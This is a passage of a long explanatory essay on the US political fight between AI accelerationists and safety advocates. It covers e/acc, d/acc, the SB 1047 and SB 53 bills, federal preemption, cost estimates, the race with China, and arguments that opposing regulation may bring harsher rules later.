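# Accelerationists, safety advocates and the strategy of opposing AI regulation

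## Who are the accelerationists and the safety advocates in AI policy?

In American politics, accelerationists want companies to develop and deploy artificial intelligence (AI) quickly and oppose most new rules aimed specifically at it. Safety advocates want binding rules on the most advanced AI because it could do severe harm, including causing human extinction. Their dispute took its present form in 2022 and 2023, largely on Twitter and in open letters, and has since continued in Congress, state legislatures, the White House and election campaigns. Most of the contested rules concern frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable models. Lawmakers usually define these companies by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes also by their revenue.

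Both labels are loose. "Accelerationist" covers anonymous posters, venture capitalists and White House officials. "Safety advocate" covers people who want companies to publish their safety plans and people who want governments to halt AI development altogether. Accelerationists tend to call all of them "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

### From a Twitter joke to the White House

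In May 2022 a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a jab at effective altruism, the philanthropic movement whose members had long worried about AI. Jezos later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an early history of the movement. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon. In a March 2023 conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

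Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the doctrine in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argued from physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, that life and intelligence are products of this tendency, and that companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources in the same way. They see a market economy as a form of intelligence that finds uses for energy no planner would find. Their case against regulation relies on a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. They argue that regulation slows adaptation by reducing the variety of things people try, and that regulators try to steer a chaotic system with models far too simple for it.

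The step from biology to policy is weak because Fisher's theorem concerns reproductive success, and a society could adapt very fast towards a state that its members would hate. Jezos and bayeslord are open about where their reasoning may lead, and say they have no particular allegiance to biological life. Yet according to The New Atlantis, both have said repeatedly that they support work on alignment, meaning efforts to make AI act in keeping with human welfare. They object to letting fear guide the technology.

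Andreessen (2023) brought a version of these ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology, and that only technology can sustain it indefinitely, because populations are ageing and shrinking and resources are limited. He considers AI the most general technology, a "universal problem solver", and concludes that delaying it causes deaths. He calls it "a form of murder" to block AI that could have prevented a death. His list of enemies includes "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle, but also monopolies and regulatory capture (when established companies bend regulation to their own advantage). He names Jezos and bayeslord among the manifesto's "patron saints".

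Even sympathetic listeners thought the tone was unwise. In a Twitter discussion in March 2023, the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders that they were "freaking people out" and prompting non-profits to agitate for regulation. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) made a similar complaint about the manifesto's closing pages a day after it came out.

Andreessen had presented techno-optimism as a material philosophy, not a political one, but he soon moved towards Donald Trump's campaign. The New York Times traced the move to President Biden's proposal for a minimum tax on billionaires, according to Wikipedia's article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, several technology investors took posts in or near the White House, and commentators began speaking of a "tech right". Anton Leicht, an analyst who writes about AI politics,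 considers the investor David Sacks its most prominent member. Leicht credits the group with the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 programme for American AI, and with holding off stricter controls on exports to China.

Leicht argues that the tech right offers a president expertise, business ties and campaign money but hardly any voters, so it does best on issues that matter little to people when they choose a candidate. Leicht uses the same logic to explain why Sacks attacks safety advocates, who mostly like technology, more fiercely than critics who don't. No Republican senator belongs to the safety movement, so attacking it causes no conflict within the party. Showing equal scorn for worries about jobs or children's mental health would start a fight with powerful Republicans. This explanation is an inference about motive, and Leicht grants that old Silicon Valley feuds and the safety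 movement's own mistakes also play a part.

In 2026, Vox placed OpenAI, Meta and Google nearer the accelerationist end of the debate and contrasted them with Anthropic, which argues that governments and AI labs must guide AI's progress carefully.

One branch of accelerationism differs enough to have its own name, d/acc. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a 10,000-word essay in late 2023 that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin (2025) restated the idea a year later in *d/acc*. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, and to favour them over technologies that help people attack. His examples include clean indoor air, early detection of epidemics through wastewater, vaccines with open-source instructions,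 and secure software.

The reasoning behind d/acc is political. Buterin expects that where attack is easier than defence, the result will be either repeated catastrophe or a protector who takes charge and never gives up power. Plain e/acc doesn't solve this problem, and neither does central control of technology, since the danger often comes from the centre. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quoted Buterin's complaint that both sides have too many plans that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

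### From a pause letter to transparency laws

Worry about advanced AI is much older than e/acc. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the subject in 2005, but this concern remained the hobby of a small subculture until the success of ChatGPT in late 2022.

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk both signed, and by early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. No pause followed. The letter also proposed measures that have remained in political debate longer than the pause: new regulators for AI, tracking of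 highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, independent audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Because the statement proposed no law, people who would later disagree sharply about legislation could all sign it.

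The first big test came in California with SB 1047, a 2024 state bill. It would have required developers to submit safety plans, undergo independent audits and answer in court for harms if their models cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to suggest alternatives. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) describes the path from the veto to SB 53, a milder 2025 law that focuses on transparency and whistleblower protection and requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed the bill while other major companies opposed it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 as better balanced.

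Safety advocates now mainly ask legislators to require published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports. Some consider this far too little. Tran places Yudkowsky and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo among those who want to slow or halt development until people can understand and control the systems, and who call for licences for frontier models, compulsory audits before release and an international body to coordinate standards.

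### The sceptics

Accelerationists and safety advocates both expect enormously powerful machines to arrive soon. A third group, the sceptics, doubts this. Tran takes this three-way division from the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain.

The best-known moderate sceptics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but were still "normal" technologies. They rejected treating AI as a separate species. Their emphasis has since shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on the prospect of AI improving itself. They still dispute how fast society will change, arguing that people and organisations adapt more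 slowly than models improve. They would put resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm, at the centre of policy.

Other sceptics go much further. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies and has served as marketing since it was coined for a 1956 research project. The writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "word guessing program", a description that has become standard on the intellectual left, according to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. The description fits how engineers first train a language model, but it does not limit what the trained model can do.

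Senator Bernie Sanders fits better among the populist critics, though Transformer presents him as an exception on the left for warning about AI's dangers. Populist critics are people on the left or right who oppose the AI industry mainly over jobs, power bills, children or corporate power. They may think AI is a fraud, think it will soon become superintelligent, or have no opinion either way.

### How dangerous is AI, and would rules help?

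Commentators often place everyone on one line from accelerationist to doomer. Frazier wrote in *The End of the AI Binary* (May 2026) that this scheme had collapsed. One problem with it is that it conflates how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe with whether government rules would help, and people answer those two questions independently.

Bengio, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo think AI poses a grave danger and want it regulated. Most people mean this combination of views when they talk about AI safety.

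Buterin also takes the danger seriously but has little faith in ordinary safety regulation. Rules written for current technology become outdated. SB 1047 relied on training cost to decide which models to cover, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a very strong model for about $6 million. Governments also exempt their militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster. He would start instead with legal liability for users, then extend it to the companies that offer or build the AI, and perhaps to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks.

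If that proved too weak, Buterin would want to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running, and if one signature were missing, all the chips would stop. This fallback is more drastic than anything in SB 1047, so Buterin's doubts are about detailed safety statutes rather than strict controls in general.

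Altman has also combined alarm about AI with opposition to regulation, but in a less philosophical way. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the opposite combination of views to Buterin's. In Tran's account, sceptics like them consider bias, fraud and corporate concentration more pressing than a hypothetical superintelligence, and they favour government remedies: wider powers for the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency), audits of hiring software for bias, and antitrust cases against AI companies.

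Andreessen holds that the fears are unwarranted and that restraining AI will cause deaths. The economist Robin Hanson favours a similar policy for more unusual reasons. A reply evidently written by Hanson, under a 2026 post against pause rules on his blog Overcoming Bias, says that AI is unlikely to kill all humans soon and that a successful AI civilisation would have high value even without humans. Anyone who holds the latter view has less reason to fear human extinction from AI.

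### The American machinery

In the United States, Congress and the fifty state legislatures can each turn these views into law. A state may regulate companies that do business within its borders, so a law in California, home to most of the leading laboratories, can shape what those laboratories do everywhere. A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which is called preemption, and Congress decides how broadly it applies. Congress can set a "floor", a minimum that leaves stricter state rules in place, as the federal minimum wage does, or a "ceiling", which bars states from going further.

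A third possibility is a moratorium on state AI laws, which would ban them for a set period with no federal rules to replace them. Leicht called this "empty" preemption in *Failing the Future* in April 2026. Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year moratorium in 2025.

Federal laws are hard to pass. Both chambers of Congress must approve the same text, and a minority in the Senate can filibuster, or prolong debate indefinitely, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Neither party has held 60 seats for many years, so most bills need votes from both. Budget bills can avoid a filibuster through a special procedure, but only for provisions that mainly concern taxes and spending. The filibuster helps accelerationists block new federal duties, but it also makes it harder for them to get a federal law that overrides the states.

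A president can veto a bill, and Congress can then enact it only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Governors have the same power over state bills, and California's governor used it to stop SB 1047 after both houses of the legislature had passed it. Presidents also issue executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies. A president can use one to direct government lawyers to sue a state, or to have officials attach conditions to grants where the law allows. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the next president can cancel it.

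AI executives, companies and investors fund election spending through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC, launched in August 2025 with funding from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Its stated aim was to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda". Vox reported that Anthropic launched a super PAC in 2026 for candidates who favour regulation.

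### Two arguments about strategy

Opponents of regulation can block a bill at many points in this system, and accelerationists and safety advocates both argue about whether opponents should do so.

The backfire argument, which Leicht makes to accelerationists, is that fighting moderate AI rules only delays regulation, because public pressure for it keeps building. Lawmakers will eventually act in haste, using other people's drafts, and produce rules that are worse for the industry, or for everyone, than the ones on offer earlier.

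The alarm argument is that public warnings of an AI catastrophe, including some from AI companies' own chief executives, harm the industry by teaching voters and lawmakers to fear it. According to this argument, the companies face harsher laws and a more hostile public than they would have without the warnings.

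## Why do accelerationists oppose new AI rules, and what is the reply?

Neither argument about strategy settles whether the rules are worth having. Accelerationists think they mostly aren't, and their practical reasons have little to do with physics or Fisher's theorem. The technology investor Elad Gil collected many of these reasons in *AI Regulation*, about nine months after ChatGPT's release. Gil opposes regulating AI now, though he calls himself a short-term optimist and a long-term "doomer". He expects AI to threaten humanity's existence over a span of decades and would regulate it once it does.

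### The benefits lost to delay

Gil points to Med-PaLM 2, a Google model that he says already outperformed medical experts, and imagines expert medical advice on every phone in the world. He expects similar gains from automatic translation of teaching material and from tutors that adapt to each student. If a rule holds back such services, the people who would have used them go without, and nobody counts those people. Andreessen makes the same point in an extreme form with his charge of murder.

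Opponents of regulation cite nuclear power, medicines and environmental review as proof that this happens. Gil wrongly writes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, has approved no new reactor design since the 1970s. The commission has certified several, including Westinghouse's AP1000, and a reactor of that design entered commercial service in Georgia in July 2023. Gil's broader point still holds, since American utilities ordered almost no new reactors after the late 1970s, while France still gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. On medicines, he notes that companies developed covid-19 vaccines in under a year once regulators relaxed their procedures. On environmental review, a 1970 law requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. The project's opponents can sue over the study, which often adds years.

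In each case an official must give approval first. Officials who approve a harmful drug get the blame, while those who delay a good one rarely do, so it is safer for them to be cautious. AI rules would have the same problem if developers needed a licence to release a model, as Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo want. The best-known state bills were milder. The law professor Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, points out that SB 1047 and New York's similar RAISE Act let companies choose their own safeguards. Both also barred private lawsuits, which are a major reason environmental review is slow.

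The vaccine example gives Gil only limited support. The manufacturers still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, and regulators saved time by letting stages overlap and reviewing data as it arrived. Regulators could move fast because they trusted the tests. Bronwyn Howell contrasts medicines with AI in *Regulating AI*, an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. With a new medicine, it is fairly obvious who might suffer, and earlier testing gives some idea of a safe dose. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. Without one, drug-style approval is hard to design, but it is also hard to be confident that a model is safe without approval.

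If a rule somehow delayed all of AI by a year, US output would be about 0.2 per cent lower in the worst year, or roughly $80 billion. A duty to publish a safety plan would delay only a small fraction of that output. These figures are based on *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group. It estimates that AI will make US output 1.5 per cent higher in 2035 than it would be without AI, with the largest one-year contribution, about 0.2 percentage points, in 2032. But the estimate leaves out AI's effect on innovation, where accelerationists expect the largest gains. If AI is about to find cures for major diseases, a year's delay would do far more harm than these figures include.

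### Lawmakers' grasp of the technology

Gil thinks people in AI who ask for regulation are naive about what they would get. Some told him they imagined the government inviting the smartest researchers to set policy. He expects officials who may know little about the subject, have political motives and careers to think of, and give different answers depending on which part of an agency handles the case. The technology also changes quickly. DeepSeek's cheap model, which Buterin cites, shows how soon a threshold based on training cost can become outdated.

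This is a good argument against detailed technical instructions but a weaker one against rules in general. Salib argues that broad standards, such as a duty to take "appropriate" precautions, have advantages when nobody yet knows which precautions are best. A government that knows little also has good reason to collect information. Gil himself supports incident reporting modeled on aviation's, with many reports kept confidential, so that regulators can track harms and near misses. SB 53 later required this kind of reporting.

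In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued that governments' incentives make them bad at preventing extinction, even when they understand the technology. Politicians answer to voters in one country before the next election, while most of the harm from an extinction would fall on other countries and later generations. Governments also want powerful AI for their own purposes, including military ones. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses very short stories to explore how heavy regulation might raise that risk. Its author doesn't expect every story to come true, and made some of them mutually exclusive on purpose, but strongly expects more than one of the underlying dynamics to occur if heavy rules pass.

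Tabarrok's objection also applies to companies, which have short horizons too and answer to even fewer people. Governments have also sometimes acted well on distant, global harms. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production worldwide. Gil's standard for AI, that regulators should wait for tangible examples of harm, would have ruled out the 1978 ban. American clean-air law is another success. Pollution fell a long way while the economy kept growing.

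Those laws worked largely because inspectors could measure the pollutant and manufacturers could find substitutes. Frontier AI, like the CFC industry, has few producers, but no instrument measures how close a model is to causing a disaster, and no safer product does the same job. Audits and incident reports might eventually provide some of the missing measurements, which is one reason to start with them.

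### Capture by incumbents

Gil finds it unsurprising that the leading AI companies were calling for regulation in 2023, because he thinks rules would preserve their lead. He argues that rules raise the cost of entering a market, as clinical trials do for medicines, and claims that Moderna is the only new drug company in almost 40 years to reach a value of $40 billion. He adds that regulators grow close to the firms they oversee, often because they hope to work for those firms later.

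Since then, the companies have mostly acted as if frontier rules would not protect them. Most of the largest developers opposed SB 53, and OpenAI's president helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future. In March 2025, responding to a White House request for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI offered the federal government a voluntary partnership in return for relief from 781 proposed state bills. In its response, Google called for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic is the exception, and accelerationists can fairly ask what it gains from the laws it supports. But it would have to comply with those laws itself, and the $100 million training-cost threshold in SB 1047 and RAISE spared nearly all start-ups.

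The capture argument is much stronger against licensing and mandatory outside audits than against a duty to publish a plan. A new company might wait months for a license that an established rival already had. If a law required outside audits while few auditors existed, the largest customers would probably get them first.

### Fifty sets of rules

Business groups put more weight on the cost of obeying different laws in different states. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* asked Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws while it worked on a national framework. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce reports that 65 per cent of small businesses worry about compliance and litigation costs from conflicting rules. Crenshaw's best example is California's privacy regulator, which turned one line of a statute into a ten-page rule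 on algorithms, at a projected cost to business of more than half a billion dollars.

Salib replied in June 2025 that no state yet had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not conflict with any other. Other states could copy it more easily than write their own, and Congress could still step in if contradictory laws accumulated. An essay on the New York State Senate's website, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, adds that no coherent national law was on offer, so Americans were choosing between state laws and almost no lasting federal law. These replies work for rules on a handful of frontier developers, but they don't answer Crenshaw's complaint about rules for ordinary companies that use AI in hiring, lending or health care, where state laws are more numerous and vary more.

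The most quoted estimate of what the patchwork of state AI laws costs comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which according to CFO Dive lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035.

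Cheaper contracts would account for $39 billion of this. The government spends about $126 billion a year on consultants, accountants, lawyers and other professional services, or roughly $1.3 trillion over ten years. Wagener starts from a CCIA finding that workers who use AI are 15 per cent more productive. He supposes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 per cent, multiplies the two figures to get a 3 per cent saving, and expects competition to make contractors pass it on.

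The multiplication is correct only if an extra 20 workers in every 100 take up AI, not if existing use rises by 20 per cent. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, firms employing 32 per cent of workers used AI in some business function in the winter of 2025–26. A 20 per cent increase on that is about 6 workers in 100, which would reduce the saving to around $12 billion. The figure for professional services would be somewhat higher, since more firms there use AI.

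The estimate of the other $561 billion, which is extra tax revenue, has a much larger problem. Wagener takes Arnon's 1.5 per cent, spreads it evenly over the decade, and assumes that the government collects 17.3 per cent of the added output. This gives $659 billion of extra output and $114 billion of extra tax in 2035. But Arnon compared an economy with AI to one without it, and his calculation did not involve state laws. Crediting the whole gain to preemption means assuming that AI will add nothing to American output for ten years unless Congress overrides the states.

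Wagener's estimate of the savings from preemption alone is implausible because it exceeds two other forecasts of the savings from AI as a whole. In a very preliminary analysis, Arnon estimated that AI could reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same decade. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* put the reduction in federal debt at about $435 billion by 2035. The Congressional Budget Office, Congress's official forecaster, already includes productivity gains from wider use of AI in its baseline, which CBO (2026) based on laws in place in early December 2025, when no federal preemption existed.

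Wagener had published a lower figure for CCIA six months earlier, in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The total more than doubled because Wagener changed the forecasts that went into it.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed rise in adoption from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
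| Extra tax revenue | up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | up to $269 billion | about $600 billion |

A fairer calculation would also apply Wagener's 20 per cent to the tax revenue. If preemption raised AI's contribution to output by a fifth, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion, and the total would be about $150 billion, even with the generous figure for contracts. That total still depends on the 20 per cent, which Wagener assumes rather than derives from data.

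The limited evidence on AI adoption gives little support for a large effect from regulation. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that about 63 per cent of North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI said it didn't apply to their operations. Roughly 22 per cent mentioned a lack of knowledge, about as many mentioned privacy or security, and 7 per cent mentioned cost. Smith gives no figure for regulation, so it may still matter to some of these businesses.

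Usage data from Anthropic's Claude also show no sign yet of the slowdown that Wagener predicts. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that use per working-age resident was highest in the District of Columbia, followed by Utah, California, New York and Virginia. By CCIA's own count, the average state enacted 2.6 AI laws in 2025, while Utah enacted ten, New York and Virginia five each, and California three. However, rich states with large technology industries may simply use Claude more and pass more AI laws, and many of the laws were too new to have had any effect.

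### The race with China

Gil warned in 2023 that American rules would drive AI development overseas. By 2025 politicians had turned this into an argument about national security. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the fullest reply. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight, so governments should wait to regulate until they have an unassailable lead. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a lead won by deregulation lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

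America's lead over China in AI narrowed on two measures that Abiri cites from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. On a popular site where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps shrank even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power. Abiri credits cheaper training, openly published models and researchers who change jobs.

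Part of the convergence is an artefact of the tests, because the gap in scores has to close once both countries' models score near the maximum, however the models compare on other tasks. Still, if followers catch up by learning from the leader, a slower leader also gives them less to learn from, so a modest American delay might shrink the lead only slightly. Accelerationists' best reply, which Abiri himself allows, is that a one-year lead could matter a great deal if it brought a decisive advantage. People who expect AI to speed up AI research think it might bring one.

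**Do rules slow developers?** Abiri's evidence comes largely from environmental policy, where a 2017 review that he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. He goes too far when he says that environmental standards created the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, since subsidies also helped both. China is a closer comparison. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to register algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values", and Chinese developers narrowed the gap while subject to them. But Beijing also dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, reportedly to support the industry, which suggests that Chinese officials think some rules do slow developers.

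**Does being first make a country safer?** Abiri argues that lightly governed AI will first help people who spread disinformation or attack computer systems, later help people who want biological weapons, and finally produce systems nobody can control. His own evidence on how fast the technology spreads weakens the claim about biological weapons. If foreign models match American ones within months, safeguards on American models can't keep a dangerous ability from terrorists for much longer than that. American rules can do more about dangers that begin inside American laboratories, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, and winning the race doesn't protect a country from those.

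### Leaving it to the courts

Gil also complains that people who want AI laws overlook the laws that already cover fraud, hacking and physical harm. The newsletter From the New World compares AI to email. When someone runs a scam by email, the law punishes the scammer, not the inventor of the email protocol. On this view, courts can deal with AI case by case, after someone has been harmed, and legislators don't need to guess what harm AI will cause.

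The comparison holds if a human wrongdoer exists and can pay. When a model does something nobody intended, there is no scammer to punish. Courts might hold the developer responsible, but a disaster that killed thousands could cost more than the company is worth, and beyond that point its shareholders lose nothing more if the disaster is larger. Liability therefore deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes.

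*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a mathematical model to describe a further problem. One company provides an AI model, other firms adapt it for their customers, and each spends on safety according to its own interest. The amounts they spend differ from what would be best for the industry as a whole. In this model, a safety standard for the finished products never lowers spending on safety, though it may raise or lower profits. A standard for the provider leads the other firms to spend less on safety, because the provider has done some of the work for them. If that standard is too strict, the provider may leave the market, so accelerationists can also find support in the model.

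Inside companies, regulation seems to carry influence that general legal risk does not. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, found that staff who work on responsible AI often win support from managers by citing regulation, including rules that have not yet taken effect.

Liability works only if people can sue, and there was disagreement about whether the ten-year moratorium of 2025 would have let them. Alliance for the Future (2025), an accelerationist group, told the Senate that the moratorium would preserve existing protections that apply to all technologies. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argues that the wording was broad enough to block civil suits for fraud, discrimination and wrongful death whenever an AI system was involved. If so, the moratorium would have removed the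 remedy that Gil and others consider sufficient.

### A bird in the hand

Salib's essay is mainly about a different group of opponents, who accept that AI could soon cause mass-casualty disasters and that narrow rules against such disasters would be justified, but who oppose the actual bills. Salib, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, names three writers he admires: Frazier, who had opposed the RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who had criticised SB 1047.

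Frazier thought RAISE's penalties of $10 million to $30 million might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. He doubted that New York's attorney general had the resources to enforce the law well, found terms such as "unreasonable" ambiguous, and feared a shortage of independent auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had made mostly similar points about SB 1047. Without disputing these criticisms, Salib replies that most of them would apply to any law, since every statute has vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. He thinks rejecting such a bill and demanding federal action makes sense only if one can describe a better law and has reason to think Congress will offer it. He saw little sign of either in June 2025, with an administration openly hostile to safety rules.

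The critics can reasonably answer that a shortage of people qualified to audit frontier models is a specific problem that most laws don't face, and that a bill that depends on such audits might well fail because of it. Ball and Rozenshtein also had an objection that redrafting a New York or California bill could not meet. They thought that one state's attitude to risk should not bind the whole country, and proposed that Congress bar states from "model-based regulation", a term used in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a post in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Their position is consistent, but, as Salib says, it may leave the country without any such rules for years while Congress does nothing.

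Events in California went partly against Salib's warning that if bills like SB 1047 failed, the likely result would be a worse law or none. After SB 1047 failed, the state passed SB 53, which Ball welcomed. So at least one of the three was willing to accept a real law, even a state one, when he thought it was well made, though this doesn't show that opponents can count on such results. Safety advocates had more reason to regret getting SB 53 instead of SB 1047, because it left out the independent audits and much of the liability for harm that the earlier bill would have imposed.

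## How could opposing regulation lead to later and worse rules?

The opponents of SB 1047 defeated a strict bill and got a milder law a year later. Leicht, who argues in *Failing the Future* that opposing regulation can backfire, expects the opposite in national politics, where opposition now would lead to stricter rules later. Leicht shares several of the accelerationists' aims, including fast adoption of AI across the American economy, and objects mainly to their tactics.

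### Leicht's argument

Leicht assumes that Congress will eventually regulate AI comprehensively, and says nobody seriously doubts it. By the spring of 2026 the two sides were at a stalemate, with neither the moratorium on state laws that accelerationists wanted nor the substantial federal duties that their opponents wanted. Leicht thinks this was a poor result for accelerationists, whose allies held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and that the stalemate could not last.

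According to Leicht, accelerationists eventually lose their say over what the law contains. Stalling works well while the question is whether to regulate, but people who insist that the country needs no law can't easily propose one. An accelerationist might prefer spending on society's resilience to restricting developers, for example, but can't suggest it without admitting that a danger exists. When a serious incident or a dramatic poll finally moves Congress, legislators will look for finished proposals and find ones written by other people. Accelerationists had already gone from seeking a broad moratorium to seeking narrower exemptions, and then promised a national framework before they had written one.

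Meanwhile, without minimal rules, more people will get hurt as the least careful companies take risks that a basic law would have stopped. Each incident will turn more voters against the whole industry. Leicht estimates that the abilities of frontier models become widely available after about nine months. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. Leicht then thought it quite plausible that AI would be misused to cause serious harm before the next presidential election. AI's benefits do little to offset the political backlash, because people notice a harm and whom to blame for it more readily than they notice that AI has made something cheaper or better.

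The argument ends with the 2028 presidential primaries, in which each party's most committed voters have the most influence. Leicht imagines Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, using a debate to call for a pause on AI because it endangers American lives and jobs. A moderate rival would need a good answer, and preferably a law to point to. Without one, moderates will either abandon the industry or lose. Accelerationists may feel safe because Vice President Vance, the Republican frontrunner, can hardly disown the administration's record, but Leicht argues that Vance still has time to change course and that the administration has passed so little domestic AI policy that there isn't much to disown.

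Leicht therefore expects legislators to scramble for policies in about 2028, improvising or borrowing from the radical flanks. To prevent this, Leicht wants accelerationists to work out an answer for moderates now, test it in polls and then, after the 2026 midterms, pass a law that moderates can campaign on. The law would have to be broader than the industry would like, with at least some help for workers and some outside oversight of developers. Political money would go to moderates who support the law rather than to attacks on people who want regulation.

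The argument's starting assumption is easier to doubt than Leicht allows. Congress has debated a general consumer privacy law for about two decades but had not passed one by the end of 2025, although most Americans say they want more protection. An industry that blocks a federal law for that long has arguably won, even if about twenty states have passed their own laws in the meantime.

### What counts as a worse rule

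A later rule can be worse by costing the industry more, reducing the risk less, or both. A strict audit law might cost developers a lot but prevent disasters. Accelerationists would then regret having fought the milder version, while safety advocates would be glad of that opposition. A law that cost developers little and accomplished nothing would be worse for the public, but the industry would be happy with it. A licensing scheme that delayed harmless products for a year and missed a dangerous model inside a laboratory would be worse for everybody.

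Leicht predicts this last kind of result, which is good for neither accelerationists nor safety advocates. The warning to accelerationists depends only on the later law being more costly. The claim that the law will also be less effective matters to safety advocates, who might otherwise be content to watch the industry's strategy fail. This second claim is harder to establish, and most of the relevant research comes from other industries.

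### Why laws come in a rush

The political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of how an issue suddenly becomes urgent. Legislators ignore most problems most of the time. When a "focusing event", such as an accident or a scandal, coincides with a change in the national mood, it opens what Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates then push proposals they have often had for years, presenting them as the solution to what has just happened.

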